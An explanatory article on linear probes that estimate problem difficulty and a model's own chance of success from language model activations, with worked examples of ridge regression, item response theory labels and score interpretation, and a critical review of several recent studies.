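# Linear probes for problem difficulty in language model activations

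## What is a difficulty probe, and what is it trained to predict?

A difficulty probe is a small regression that estimates how hard a problem is from a language model's activations. A researcher gives the language model a problem and copies one of the vectors it computes before it generates the first word of its answer. The regression multiplies each number in that vector by a weight and adds up the results to produce a difficulty score. This process does not change the language model.

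The probe is deliberately simple because a large neural network attached to the same vector might compute the difficulty on its own, and its success would reveal little about the language model. A weighted sum can do little computation, so if it predicts difficulty well, the language model has already computed something closely related to difficulty. It is harder to tell whether this is difficulty itself, or a topic or style of wording that tends to go with hard problems.

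Researchers had earlier used linear probes to read properties such as truthfulness and political perspective. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) applied the method to difficulty across 60 models. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) then tested whether activations from before the answer also predict when the model will fail. The work is partly motivated by the fact that long reasoning on every problem takes a lot of compute, and an estimate that needs only one pass over the prompt could show which problems need it. Nearly all the evidence comes from mathematics and programming problems, and from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A probe needs the model's activations, which companies that offer a model only through an interface don't usually share.

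### Where the probe reads

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It predicts the next token, appends it, and repeats. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes how the model looks up a vector for each token in a table and then refines that vector layer by layer. In each layer, attention brings in information from the positions of other tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation.

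A difficulty probe typically reads one of the many hidden states that a model produces for each problem. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for example, has 32 layers, so a prompt of 100 tokens produces 3,200 hidden states. Each hidden state has 4,096 entries, for a total of about 13 million numbers.

The layers don't overwrite each other's work. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update at layer $\ell$ as

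$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

so each layer adds its two outputs to what was there before. This running sum is the residual stream. The name refers to the adding, as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains, and later papers usually cite Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, for it. The residual stream is also in the account of *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) the only channel through which the parts of the model communicate across layers and positions. That makes it the obvious place to attach a probe. Anything one layer computes and a later layer uses has to pass through it.

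We also have to choose the token at which to read these vectors. Before a chat model receives a question, software wraps the question in a chat template, a fixed set of markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. After the question, the Qwen2.5 template adds a marker that closes the user's turn, a line break, a marker that opens a new turn, the word "assistant" and another line break. The template for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, ends with a marker for the assistant's turn and one that opens its reasoning. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS has its own template.

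These template tokens suit a probe because they come after the whole question. Each position in these models can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so a hidden state in the middle of the question contains nothing about the text that follows. *Language-Switching Triggers* points out that the last template token is the only position with access to the entire input. The model also predicts the first token of its answer from that position.

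Another advantage of using the hidden state at the word "assistant" is that the fixed template puts the same token there for every problem. Any difference between two problems' hidden states at that token must therefore come from the text before it. Hidden states at the end of the question would differ partly because the tokens differ, since one question might end in a question mark and another in the number 57.

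### The regression

Write $h$ for the hidden state, with $D$ entries. The probe is

$$\text{predicted difficulty} = w\cdot h + b = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_Dh_D + b$$

where $w$ is a list of $D$ weights and $b$ is a constant. Suppose, to make it workable by hand, that hidden states had only two entries, and that training had produced $w = (0.6, -0.2)$ and $b = 0.3$. An easy problem with hidden state $(0.1, 1.0)$ gets $0.06 - 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.16$. A hard one with hidden state $(0.9, 0.2)$ gets $0.54 - 0.04 + 0.30 = 0.80$.

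The weights also define a direction. Adding $w$ to any hidden state raises the prediction by $0.6^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.40$, while adding $(0.2, 0.6)$, which is perpendicular to $w$, changes the prediction by $0.12 - 0.12 = 0$. So the weight vector of a difficulty probe points from easy to hard. Researchers call it the difficulty direction, and they add it to activations when they try to steer a model.

To find the weights for a continuous label, the studies here use ridge regression. It chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise

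$$\sum_i (y_i - w\cdot h_i - b)^2 + \lambda\,(w_1^2 + \dots + w_D^2)$$

where $y_i$ is the labelled difficulty of problem $i$. The first term penalises wrong predictions and the second penalises large weights. The second term matters a great deal with this kind of data. Lugoloobi and Russell sample 500 problems per dataset and train on 400 of them at a time. With 4,096 weights and 400 problems, an unpenalised regression could reproduce every training label exactly, noise included, and would then do badly on new problems. A larger $\lambda$ forces smaller weights and a smoother fit. Lugoloobi and colleagues try eight values of it, from 0.001 to 10,000.

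When the label is binary (the model solved the problem or failed it), researchers switch to logistic regression. It passes the same weighted sum through a curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

$$P(\text{solved}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

A logistic probe converts a weighted sum of 0 into a probability of 0.5, and a sum of 1 into 0.73. *Breaking the Pre-Sampling Barrier* (2026) uses a probe of this kind to predict "hard" rather than "solved", and its input is a preselected set of neurons instead of a full hidden state.

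Lugoloobi and colleagues leave out $b$. Adding a constant to every prediction doesn't change their order, and the scores these studies report depend only on that order. However, leaving out $b$ can still change the fitted weights.

For the reason just given, a probe has to be tested on problems it wasn't trained on. Lugoloobi and Russell use 5-fold cross-validation, in which they split the 500 problems into five groups of 100, train on four groups and test on the fifth, repeat this until each group has been the test set once, and average the five scores. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) uses a stricter version for planning problems, where each fold leaves out one entire task so that a probe can't score well just by detecting which task a problem belongs to.

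Researchers don't know in advance which layer and token will work best, so they try them all. A model with 32 layers and five template tokens gives 160 candidate probes for each value of $\lambda$. Lugoloobi and Russell found that the best probes mostly used the middle layers and the final token, with many exceptions. For programming problems, half of the best probes used the final token and the rest used one of the last five. For mathematics, the best positions ranged from the last token to the sixteenth from the end. *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses only the final prompt token and fits a ridge probe at each layer.

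The best of 160 scores is slightly inflated, because some of its lead is luck. Lugoloobi and Russell report the best cross-validated average, so their figures include some of this inflation. Lugoloobi and colleagues choose the layer, token and $\lambda$ on validation data, then score the probe once on separate test problems. (Their main text describes 5-fold cross-validation and their appendix describes a single 20% validation split, but both keep the test set separate.) For one of their competition-mathematics probes, the score fell from 0.88 on validation to 0.85 on test, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. If that drop is typical, the inflation is small.

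### Three kinds of label

A probe learns whatever its labels measure, and "difficulty" covers at least three different measurements.

Human-labelled difficulty is based on how often people solved a problem, and leaderboard-derived difficulty is based on how often a collection of other language models solved it. Both give each problem one fixed number, which a researcher can use to train a probe on any model. A model's own success rate, by contrast, depends on the model as well as the problem. The same problem can have a success rate of 0.9 for one model and 0.1 for another, and changing a model's settings can also change its rate.

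To estimate it, researchers let the model attempt the problem $K$ times, with the usual randomness in its choice of tokens. Each complete attempt is a rollout. The estimate is the share that end in the correct answer:

$$\hat{s} = \frac{\text{number of correct rollouts}}{K}$$

Lugoloobi and colleagues use 50 rollouts per problem for the Qwen models on mathematics and 5 for the larger GPT-OSS, whose rollouts take more compute. If the true success rate is 0.8, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.06 with 50 rollouts and about 0.18 with 5, and with 5 it can only take six values. The probe for GPT-OSS is therefore trained on a noisier target, regardless of what the model's activations encode.

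The label can also be binary. For greedy success, it is positive if the model answers correctly in a single attempt, always picking the most probable next token. For Maj@K, it is positive if the most frequent answer among $K$ rollouts is correct, and for Pass@K, if at least one of the $K$ rollouts is correct.

Success rate, Maj@K and Pass@K can disagree. Suppose the answer to a problem is 12 and a model's five rollouts give 12, 12, 7, 12 and 9. Its success rate is 0.6, and it succeeds under both Maj@5 and Pass@5. If the rollouts instead give 7, 7, 7, 12 and 9, the success rate is 0.2, and the model fails under Maj@5 but still succeeds under Pass@5. Maj@K also depends on how the wrong answers are spread. If a model is right 40% of the time, the correct answer usually wins the vote when the errors are scattered over many values, but usually loses when they are all the same. Lugoloobi and colleagues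 use Pass@5 for programming problems, presumably because two correct programs rarely match word for word and so can't be counted as the same answer in a vote.

The sign of a probe's weights depends on what it is trained to predict, and is easy to get wrong. Harder problems have higher human-labelled difficulty but lower success rates, so the weights of a probe for the model's own success rate point from hard to easy, the reverse of a difficulty direction.

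A few studies use labels outside these three. *Is Discrete Difficulty Sufficient?* (2026) trains a probe to predict entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, and treats the prediction as a continuous difficulty score. This score tends to rise with the difficulty levels provided in MATH500, a mathematics benchmark.

### From solve rates to difficulty scores

A raw percentage makes a poor difficulty score. If 42% of one group solve a problem and 42% of a much stronger group solve another, the second problem is harder. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, deals with this by modelling the ability of the person and the difficulty of the problem together. The version that matters here, with $\theta$ for ability and $d$ for difficulty, is

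$$P(\text{correct}) = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-(\theta-d)}}$$

where $c$ is the chance of a correct guess. Only the gap between ability and difficulty counts. Suppose a student of ability 0 faces a problem of difficulty 1 with five answer options, so that $c = 0.2$. The fraction $1/(1+e^{1})$ is 0.27, and the probability of a correct answer is $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.27$, or about 0.42. Had the difficulty been 0, the probability would have been 0.6.

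To fit the model, the statistician works backwards from the solve rates to the difficulties that best explain them. For students of ability 0, a solve rate of 60% implies a difficulty of 0, and a rate of 42% implies a difficulty of about 1.

Most difficulty probes take their labels from *Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024), a collection of problems built with this method. It has six subsets, all with scores rescaled from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest).

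| Subset | Content | Problems | Whose attempts | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC | competition mathematics | 3,975 | people | item response theory |
| Codeforces | competitive programming | 7,663 | people | Glicko-2 |
| Lichess | chess puzzles | 76,763 | people | Glicko-2 |
| GSM8K | school word problems | 1,319 | language models | item response theory |
| ARC | science questions | 1,172 | language models | item response theory |
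| Winogrande | commonsense reasoning | 1,267 | language models | item response theory |

The AMC subset is named after the American Mathematics Competitions. It includes problems from the AMC 8, 10 and 12, but also from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and the November and February rounds of the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). An AMC 10 problem about two people frosting cupcakes at different speeds scores 0.134. An HMMT February problem about how many distinct integers a 16-by-16 table can hold if no row or column has more than four scores 0.784.

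An advantage of these human labels is that they come from real contests with real stakes, but they also depend on some assumptions. The organisers publish either the percentage of entrants who solved each problem or results from which Ding and colleagues could compute it. Ding and colleagues fit the model to those percentages, not to individual answer sheets, and assume that entrants at a given contest level are equally able from year to year. To compare contests, they use difficulty ratings from 1 to 10 on a wiki popular with competition students, so the gap between an AMC 8 problem and an HMMT problem probably depends partly on the wiki editors' judgement. They also remove the multiple-choice options, so the language model can't choose from five answers or rule some out, as the students could.

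Ding and colleagues rate problems from Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests, using Glicko-2, a relative of the Elo system used in chess. Glicko-2 treats every attempt as a game between a contestant and a problem, so a problem that strong contestants fail to solve gets a high rating. The predicted chance of a win follows the same S-shaped curve as in item response theory, but Glicko-2 also tracks how uncertain each rating is and lets a contestant's ability change over time, which suits a site where people practise for years.

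GSM8K had no record of human attempts, so Ding and colleagues used results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of thousands of language models tested on the same questions. They searched for a subset of these models whose average accuracy gave a ranking of the problems as close as possible to people's ranking.

The leaderboard-derived labels on GSM8K lean towards human judgement because of how they were built, so comparing AMC with GSM8K does not cleanly separate human from machine difficulty. To check the labels, Ding and colleagues asked 50 students which of two problems was harder and found that the labels agreed with the majority on 94% of GSM8K pairs. That figure needs some discounting because they chose pairs on which average model accuracy differed by more than 10 percentage points, dropped pairs whose scores were closer together than their uncertainty, and seem to have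 used the same human rankings to select the models.

The GSM8K scores can also be very uncertain. One sample problem has a score of 0.759 with a standard deviation of 0.295, and another has a score of 0.190 with a standard deviation of 0.111. The four AMC samples have standard deviations between 0.018 and 0.085. Six examples are too few to establish how noisy each subset is, but if the pattern holds, even a perfect probe would score lower on GSM8K than on AMC, because part of what it has to predict is noise.

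### How to read the scores

For continuous labels, these studies report the Spearman correlation. It ranks the problems by predicted and by labelled difficulty, then measures how well the two rankings agree, from $-1$ (reversed order) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical order).

A Spearman correlation is easiest to interpret by looking at pairs of problems and checking how often the probe ranks the harder one higher. Suppose four problems have true ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and predicted ranks 2, 1, 4, 3. The probe orders four of the six pairs correctly, and the correlation is 0.6. If the predicted ranks are 3, 1, 2, 4, the probe still orders four pairs correctly, but the correlation is only 0.4, because one large misplacement lowers it more than several small ones.

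There is therefore no exact conversion between the two, but there is a useful approximate one. If predictions and labels follow a bivariate normal distribution (the two-variable bell curve), formulas in *The Bivariate Normal Copula* (2009) link Spearman's correlation to Kendall's, and Kendall's correlation is just the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Under that assumption a Spearman correlation $\rho$ means that the share of pairs in the right order is

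$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\!\left(2\sin\frac{\pi\rho}{6}\right)$$

A probe with a correlation of 0.87 correctly orders about 84% of problem pairs by difficulty, compared with about 73% at 0.64, about 64% at 0.40, and 50% for guessing. These three correlations span most of the range that Lugoloobi and colleagues find on competition mathematics, so strong and weak probes there differ by about 20 percentage points. The conversion is rougher for success rates from five rollouts, because many problems tie.

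For binary labels the usual score is AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen solved problem a higher probability of success than a randomly chosen failed one. For example, if three solved problems receive 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two failed ones receive 0.6 and 0.2, only one of the six solved–failed pairs is in the wrong order (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. If a model solves 92% of a benchmark, a predictor that always answers "solved" is right 92% of the time, but its AUROC is 0.5. AUROC becomes erratic when either group is very small. One GPT-OSS probe had an AUROC of 0.76 on validation data but 0.29 on a test set of 30 AIME problems, nearly all of which the model solves, so the lower score mostly reflects how the probe happened to rank a couple of failures.

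Neither score measures how close the predicted values are to the true ones. A probe that predicted 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 for problems with difficulties of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 would have a perfect Spearman correlation. True probabilities require a separate calibration step, which Lugoloobi and colleagues apply to their solved-or-failed probes.

An AUROC of 0.75 means the probe orders 75% of pairs correctly, while a Spearman correlation of 0.5 means about 67%, even though both scores lie halfway between guessing and perfection. The two metrics also use different pairs. AUROC only compares solved problems with unsolved ones, while Spearman counts every pair, including problems too close in difficulty for any probe to separate reliably. Under the same bell-curve assumption, if predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.5, splitting the labels at the median into "easy" and "hard" would give an AUROC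 of about 0.74 without any improvement in the probe.

Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that binary success is more predictable than success rate, but on their figures for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it may not be. Part of their evidence is that probes on this model reach a Spearman correlation of 0.64 for success rate and AUROCs of about 0.8 for greedy and Maj@5 success. Splitting success rates at the median would by itself turn a Spearman correlation of 0.64 into an AUROC of about 0.81, and the two sets of figures come from different problems.

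## How well do hidden states predict human-labelled difficulty?

A linear probe on almost any recent open-weight model can rank competition mathematics problems in nearly the same order as students' results do. On human-labelled problems, Lugoloobi and Russell report best Spearman correlations of 0.88 for AMC and 0.81 for Codeforces. Their best on GSM8K, which has leaderboard-derived labels, is only 0.58. Under the bell-curve approximation, the probe orders about 85% of AMC pairs and 81% of Codeforces pairs correctly.

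Both scores come from 70-billion-parameter Llama models. The AMC score comes from a version that DeepSeek trained further on solutions written by its reasoning model R1, and the Codeforces score comes from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

The two subsets look much less alike across the full list of models. The 56 AMC scores lie between 0.820 and 0.884 and the 60 Codeforces scores between 0.524 and 0.811, so the worst AMC probe does better than the best Codeforces probe. AMC has fewer scores because Lugoloobi and Russell ran four models built for coding agents on Codeforces only. It isn't clear why the AMC scores are higher, as the subsets differ in subject, problem format and labelling method, and any of these could matter.

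In both cases the probe predicts difficulty from activations at the last few tokens, some distance after the problem. The AMC prompt places the problem between two markers and follows it with several sentences about working step by step and formatting the answer. The Codeforces prompt ends with a list of rules about Python imports and input. The probe can work only if the model's attention layers carry information about the problem past this fixed text to the last few tokens.

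### Model size

To measure how scores change with model size, Lugoloobi and Russell take the best probe for each model and fit

$$1-\rho = C\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where $\rho$ is the Spearman correlation, $N$ is the number of parameters and $C$ is a constant. The left side is the gap between the probe's ranking and a perfect one. Taking logarithms of both sides turns the curve into a straight line with slope $-\alpha$, which ordinary regression can fit. They find an exponent $\alpha$ of 0.045 for AMC and 0.066 for Codeforces, and conclude that difficulty representations scale with model size.

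With an exponent of 0.045, a tenfold increase in parameters shrinks the gap by only about 10% ($10^{-0.045} \approx 0.90$). If a model with 1 billion parameters has a correlation of 0.83, the formula predicts 0.85 for 10 billion and 0.86 for 100 billion. Halving the gap would take about 5 million times as many parameters. For Codeforces, a tenfold increase shrinks the gap by about 14%.

Size also explains less than half of the differences between models on AMC. The fit has an $R^2$ of 0.40, which means that it accounts for 40% of the variation in the logarithm of the gap. Lugoloobi and Russell call this a strong relationship, but their full list of scores makes it look weaker. The average AMC scores for four groups of models are:

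| Parameters | Models | Average AMC correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 billion | 5 | 0.831 |
| 3 to 4 billion | 9 | 0.854 |
| 32 billion | 6 | 0.848 |
| 70 to 72 billion | 7 | 0.874 |

The smallest models already score 0.83. They order about 82% of pairs correctly, compared with about 84% for models roughly a hundred times larger. The 32-billion-parameter models do slightly worse than the 3- and 4-billion ones. Within the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 series, scores stay between 0.841 and 0.851 from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, then rise to 0.880 at 72 billion. The upward trend therefore depends heavily on the smallest and largest models.

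Probes on such small models do surprisingly well, given that the models can't solve many of the problems. The probe on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct has a correlation of 0.851 on AMC, which includes problems from the AIME. When Lugoloobi and colleagues gave the same model AIME problems and took a majority vote over five attempts, it got about 7% of them right. A model's hidden states can evidently indicate that people find a problem hard even if the model can't solve it. This also makes it less likely that the probe depends on the model working out much of the solution before it starts to write.

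### Instruction tuning

On Codeforces, the type of training matters more than size. A base model has only learned to predict text, while an instruction-tuned model has had further training on requests and suitable responses. The Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models come in both forms at four sizes:

| Parameters | AMC, base | AMC, instruction-tuned | Codeforces, base | Codeforces, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
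| 1 billion | 0.832 | 0.826 | 0.571 | 0.677 |
| 3 billion | 0.842 | 0.860 | 0.587 | 0.734 |
| 8 billion | 0.860 | 0.864 | 0.624 | 0.757 |
| 70 billion | 0.868 | 0.874 | 0.649 | 0.811 |

Instruction tuning makes almost no difference on AMC but adds 0.11 to 0.16 on Codeforces. The instruction-tuned model with 1 billion parameters beats the base model with 70 billion. Most Qwen2.5 models show the same pattern with smaller gains, although at 14 billion parameters the base model is slightly ahead.

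One plausible explanation is the probe's position. The chat template's tokens mark where an instruction-tuned model has to start responding, so its training encourages it to gather information about the request there. A base model's training does this less. But this would predict a gain on AMC too, unless information about mathematics problems is so easy to pick up that it reaches those tokens even without instruction tuning. Lugoloobi and Russell don't test this.

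Further training on code has mixed effects. They compare Qwen2.5-Instruct with versions given further specialised training. On Codeforces, the probe's score rises by 0.04 for the 7-billion-parameter coding model but falls by 0.06 for the 32-billion-parameter one. They suggest that specialised training may help small models refine their representation of difficulty but disrupt it in larger ones.

The apparent harm at 32 billion parameters comes from an unusually high score for the general-purpose model. The general-purpose models score between 0.612 and 0.629 up to 14 billion parameters, then jump to 0.720 at 32 billion. The instruction-tuned coding models score between 0.655 and 0.667 at every size from 1.5 to 32 billion, neither improving nor getting worse as they grow, so the Codeforces scaling trend doesn't hold in every family.

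### Layers and tokens

The Llama models closely fit the rule that the best probes use middle layers and the final token. Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers, and the best probes on its two descendants use layer 38 for AMC and layers 41 and 42 for Codeforces. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 layers, and its best Codeforces probe uses layer 16.

The large Qwen models are exceptions. They also have 80 layers, but the best AMC probe uses layer 61 and the next-to-last token on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and layer 74 on Qwen2.5-Math-72B.

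The choice of layer probably matters less than it appears from these numbers. *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* describes probes trained and tested on AMC problems in the same language, for each of 21 languages. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best layer was on average about layer 30 of 32, which seems to contradict the rule about middle layers. But reading from around layer 16 instead lowered the correlation by only 0.014. In the other three models, a similar move to an earlier layer lowered it by 0.007 to 0.015. Probes can read difficulty almost equally well from a wide range of layers, so small differences determine which layer scores highest.

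This also makes it hard to interpret how often each token gives the best probe. If several tokens give almost the same score, chance can determine which is best. The last token gives the best probe more often on Codeforces than on mathematics. Lugoloobi and Russell take this as strong evidence that models encode programming difficulty nearer the end of the prompt, but the counts don't show how far behind the other tokens were.

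### Is the best score too good?

Each score in the 60-model study is the best of many probes, so luck inflates it somewhat, but by a rough calculation the inflation is at most about 0.03. With 500 problems, a correlation near 0.87 has a standard error of about 0.01. A search over 80 layers and five tokens produces 400 probes. If all 400 were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would exceed the true value by about three standard errors.

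The real inflation should be smaller because the errors are far from independent. All 400 probes are tested on the same problems, and neighbouring layers have very similar hidden states, since each layer only adds to the previous one. If a probe scores too high by chance at layer 38, the probe at layer 39 probably will too. An uncertainty of 0.01 is still larger than the differences between the top three AMC scores (0.884, 0.880 and 0.878), so their order means little.

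The held-out test by Lugoloobi and colleagues is a better check. For AMC, they trained on 640 problems, validated on 160 and tested on 2,975. With that many test problems, the standard error is about 0.005.

| Model | Correlation on 2,975 held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 0.84 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 0.83 |
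| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 0.83 |

The earlier 60-model study includes the instruction-tuned versions of the two Qwen models, which allows a direct comparison. Their best cross-validated scores in that study were 0.832 and 0.842, lower than the held-out scores. The held-out scores are probably higher because each probe learned from 640 problems instead of 400. Any luck in the earlier scores was too small to outweigh the benefit of the extra training problems.

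The held-out test resolves most of the concern about AMC, but nobody has repeated it on the 70-billion-parameter models that gave the highest scores. The Codeforces result is less secure because it still relies on 500 problems and the best of many probes.

In the same experiment, Lugoloobi and colleagues also replaced the linear probe with a small neural network with 256 hidden units, to test whether the linear probe misses anything. The network did no better on human labels, scoring 0.83 and 0.87 on the two Qwen models and between 0.77 and 0.80 on GPT-OSS. So there is no sign that the linear probe misses information about difficulty, although 640 problems may be too few to train the network well. A regression on the words of the problem alone reaches 0.72 to 0.74 on the same test, so a good part of the ranking can be predicted without a language model.

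*A Shared Geometry*, a multilingual study by a separate group, replicated the main result. It used about 3,000 AMC problems for training and 1,000 for testing, and GPT-5.1 translated the English problems into 20 other languages. The average correlation within a language was 0.82 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.81 for Llama-3.2-3B, 0.80 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.85 for Qwen3-8B.

The Llama averages are 0.03 to 0.06 lower than Lugoloobi and Russell's scores for the same models in English. The drop is modest given that the averages include languages such as Swahili, where the translations are worse. These figures are also slightly optimistic, because the researchers used the test problems to choose both the layer and the size of the penalty.

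### The DeepMath probe

Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, report a result that seems to support the finding but concerns a different kind of label. They trained probes on DeepMath-103K, which has about 103,000 mathematics problems with difficulty ratings from 3 to 9. They read the hidden state of the last prompt token at the final layer, so their scores don't benefit from a search over positions. The Spearman correlations were 0.846 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 0.866 for a version of Qwen that DeepSeek trained on R1's solutions, and 0.820 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

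These figures are about as high as the AMC ones, but the labels came from a language model, although Lee and colleagues describe them as human annotations. In *DeepMath-103K*, He, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the rating guidelines from a wiki for competition students, asked it to rate each problem six times and averaged the ratings. They kept the problems rated 5 or higher, about 95,000, and added 8,000 easier ones from another dataset. Most of the harder problems started as questions on Math Stack Exchange, a discussion forum that has no solve rates. He and colleagues list the reliance on model ratings as a limitation of the dataset.

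The probe therefore predicts GPT-4o's rating of a problem's difficulty. This differs from human-labelled and leaderboard-derived difficulty because the rating isn't based on attempts to solve the problems. The rating may also be easier to predict, because GPT-4o has probably learned from much of the same text as Qwen and Llama. The models could therefore associate the same topics and phrasings with hard problems, whether or not those associations are correct.

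Lee and colleagues show that several models become less accurate as the difficulty rating rises, and they offer this as support for the manual labelling. The result supports using the ratings as a guide to which problems are hard for models, but it is not evidence about whether people produced the ratings.

Lee and colleagues also applied their probes, without retraining, to MATH500, a set of 500 problems whose five difficulty levels predate GPT-4o. The correlations fell to 0.47 for Qwen, 0.25 for DeepSeek's version of Qwen and 0.41 for Llama. The probes ordered 70%, 60% and 67% of pairs correctly. The average prediction still rose with every level for all three models, but only from 3.26 at level 1 to 3.85 at level 5 for DeepSeek's version.

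Some of this fall comes from differences between the datasets. Most DeepMath problems are much harder than those in MATH500, and five broad levels give a probe fewer distinctions in difficulty to rank. But the fall is large given that both datasets contain mathematics problems. A probe with a correlation of 0.87 on one set of labels can be little better than guessing on another, so we can't infer from the AMC scores how well those probes would rank problems from a different source.

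Lee and colleagues also report that difficulty perception appears mainly in the deeper layers, most clearly in the last. Their method favours this conclusion because it scores the output of attention heads throughout the model using the weights of a probe trained on the final layer. If earlier layers represent difficulty along a different direction, the probe's weights would not detect it. Their evidence is therefore compatible with the good scores that others find in the middle layers.

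### Which models the results cover

The results on human labels come from models released between July 2024 and August 2025. The 60-model study covers the Llama 3.1 and 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 series, and models that other developers built from them. The held-out test adds GPT-OSS-20B, and the multilingual replication uses only Llama and Qwen3 models. No model in any of these studies has more than 72 billion parameters.

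More recent work mostly uses other labels. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, also train ridge probes on the last prompt token, and 500 of their problems are Codeforces problems from Easy2Hard-Bench. But they replace the human ratings with difficulties estimated from the attempts of 32 language models, to use one method for programming, mathematics and logic. These estimates correlate at only 0.55 with the human Codeforces ratings and 0.42 with the levels in MATH, so a probe could predict them perfectly and still predict poorly what people find hard. The study also covers only models from 2024 and early 2025.

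*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* extends probing to a newer model series, Qwen3.5, but it covers planning tasks, and its difficulty scores come from the answers of language models such as Gemma 4 and Granite 3.3.

The newest models with a published score on human labels seem to be Qwen3 and GPT-OSS-20B. The one comparison between successive generations in the 60-model study shows little change on AMC. At 14 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Instruct scores 0.849 and Qwen3 scores 0.857, and at 32 billion they score 0.850 and 0.852. This gives no particular reason to expect the signal to disappear from newer models, but it covers only one generation change, in one company's models.

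## Are human labels easier to read than the model's own failures?

Lugoloobi and Russell argue that language models represent how hard people find a problem but predict poorly how hard other language models will find it. Their main evidence is the gap between their best scores on AMC (0.88) and on GSM8K (0.58), which has leaderboard-derived labels. All 56 models they tested on both subsets scored higher on AMC, and even the lowest AMC score (0.820) is far above the highest GSM8K score. They mention that the GSM8K labels may simply be noisier, but they favour the first explanation.

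Comparing AMC with GSM8K can't show whether human labels are easier to read, because the two subsets differ in their problems as well as their labels. Codeforces also has human labels, so comparing it with AMC shows how much the problems matter. Across the 56 models, the average correlation is about 0.85 on AMC, 0.63 on Codeforces and 0.50 on GSM8K. The gap between the two human-labelled subsets is larger than the gap between Codeforces and GSM8K. For some models, the Codeforces and GSM8K scores are close. The probe on Qwen3-4B-Base, for example, scores 0.585 on Codeforces and 0.540 on GSM8K.

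GSM8K also covers a narrower range of difficulty. It contains only school word problems, while AMC runs from a contest for 13-year-olds to the Harvard–MIT tournament. Problems of similar difficulty are harder to rank. A correlation of 0.88 means that differences in labelled difficulty account for about 77% of the variance in the probe's predictions ($0.88^2 \approx 0.77$) and errors account for the other 23%. Suppose that a second set of problems is only 40% as spread out and the probe's errors stay the same size. The variance from labelled difficulty falls from 77 to $77 \times 0.4^2 \approx 12$, while the variance from errors remains 23, so the correlation falls to $\sqrt{12/35}$, or about 0.6. That is close to the GSM8K score, even though the probe is no worse. This calculation is for ordinary correlations, but Spearman correlations behave similarly. The true ratio of the spreads is unknown,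 because Ding and colleagues rescaled each subset to run from 0 to 1.

Lugoloobi and Russell also point out that probe scores on GSM8K hardly improve with model size. The exponent is 0.020, so a tenfold increase in parameters shrinks the gap to a perfect score by less than 5%, and size explains only 12% of the variation between models. But noisy labels would have the same effect. If noise kept even a perfect probe from scoring above 0.7, a larger model could close only the part of the gap below 0.7.

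More fundamentally, neither subset's labels measure the probed model's own performance. The GSM8K labels record which problems other models failed to solve. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct gets 94.5% of GSM8K problems right by majority vote, so most of the problems those models got wrong are easy for it. A low probe score on GSM8K therefore doesn't show that a model lacks information about its own failures.

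### The same problems with two labels

Lugoloobi and colleagues ran a fairer test by changing only the label. For each model, they trained one ridge probe to predict human difficulty and another to predict the model's own success rate. Both probes used the same hidden states, the same 640 AMC training problems and the same held-out test set.

The success rates for the Qwen models come from 50 attempts per problem, each limited to 3,000 tokens. Those for GPT-OSS come from 5 attempts per problem, each limited to about 131,000 tokens. The table gives the Spearman correlations and includes the regression on the words of the problem for comparison.

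| Model | Human difficulty, probe | Own success rate, probe | Human difficulty, words only | Own success rate, words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.25 |

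Human difficulty is easier to read in every row. So the earlier conclusion holds, at least for these models and problems, even though the AMC–GSM8K comparison was a poor argument for it.

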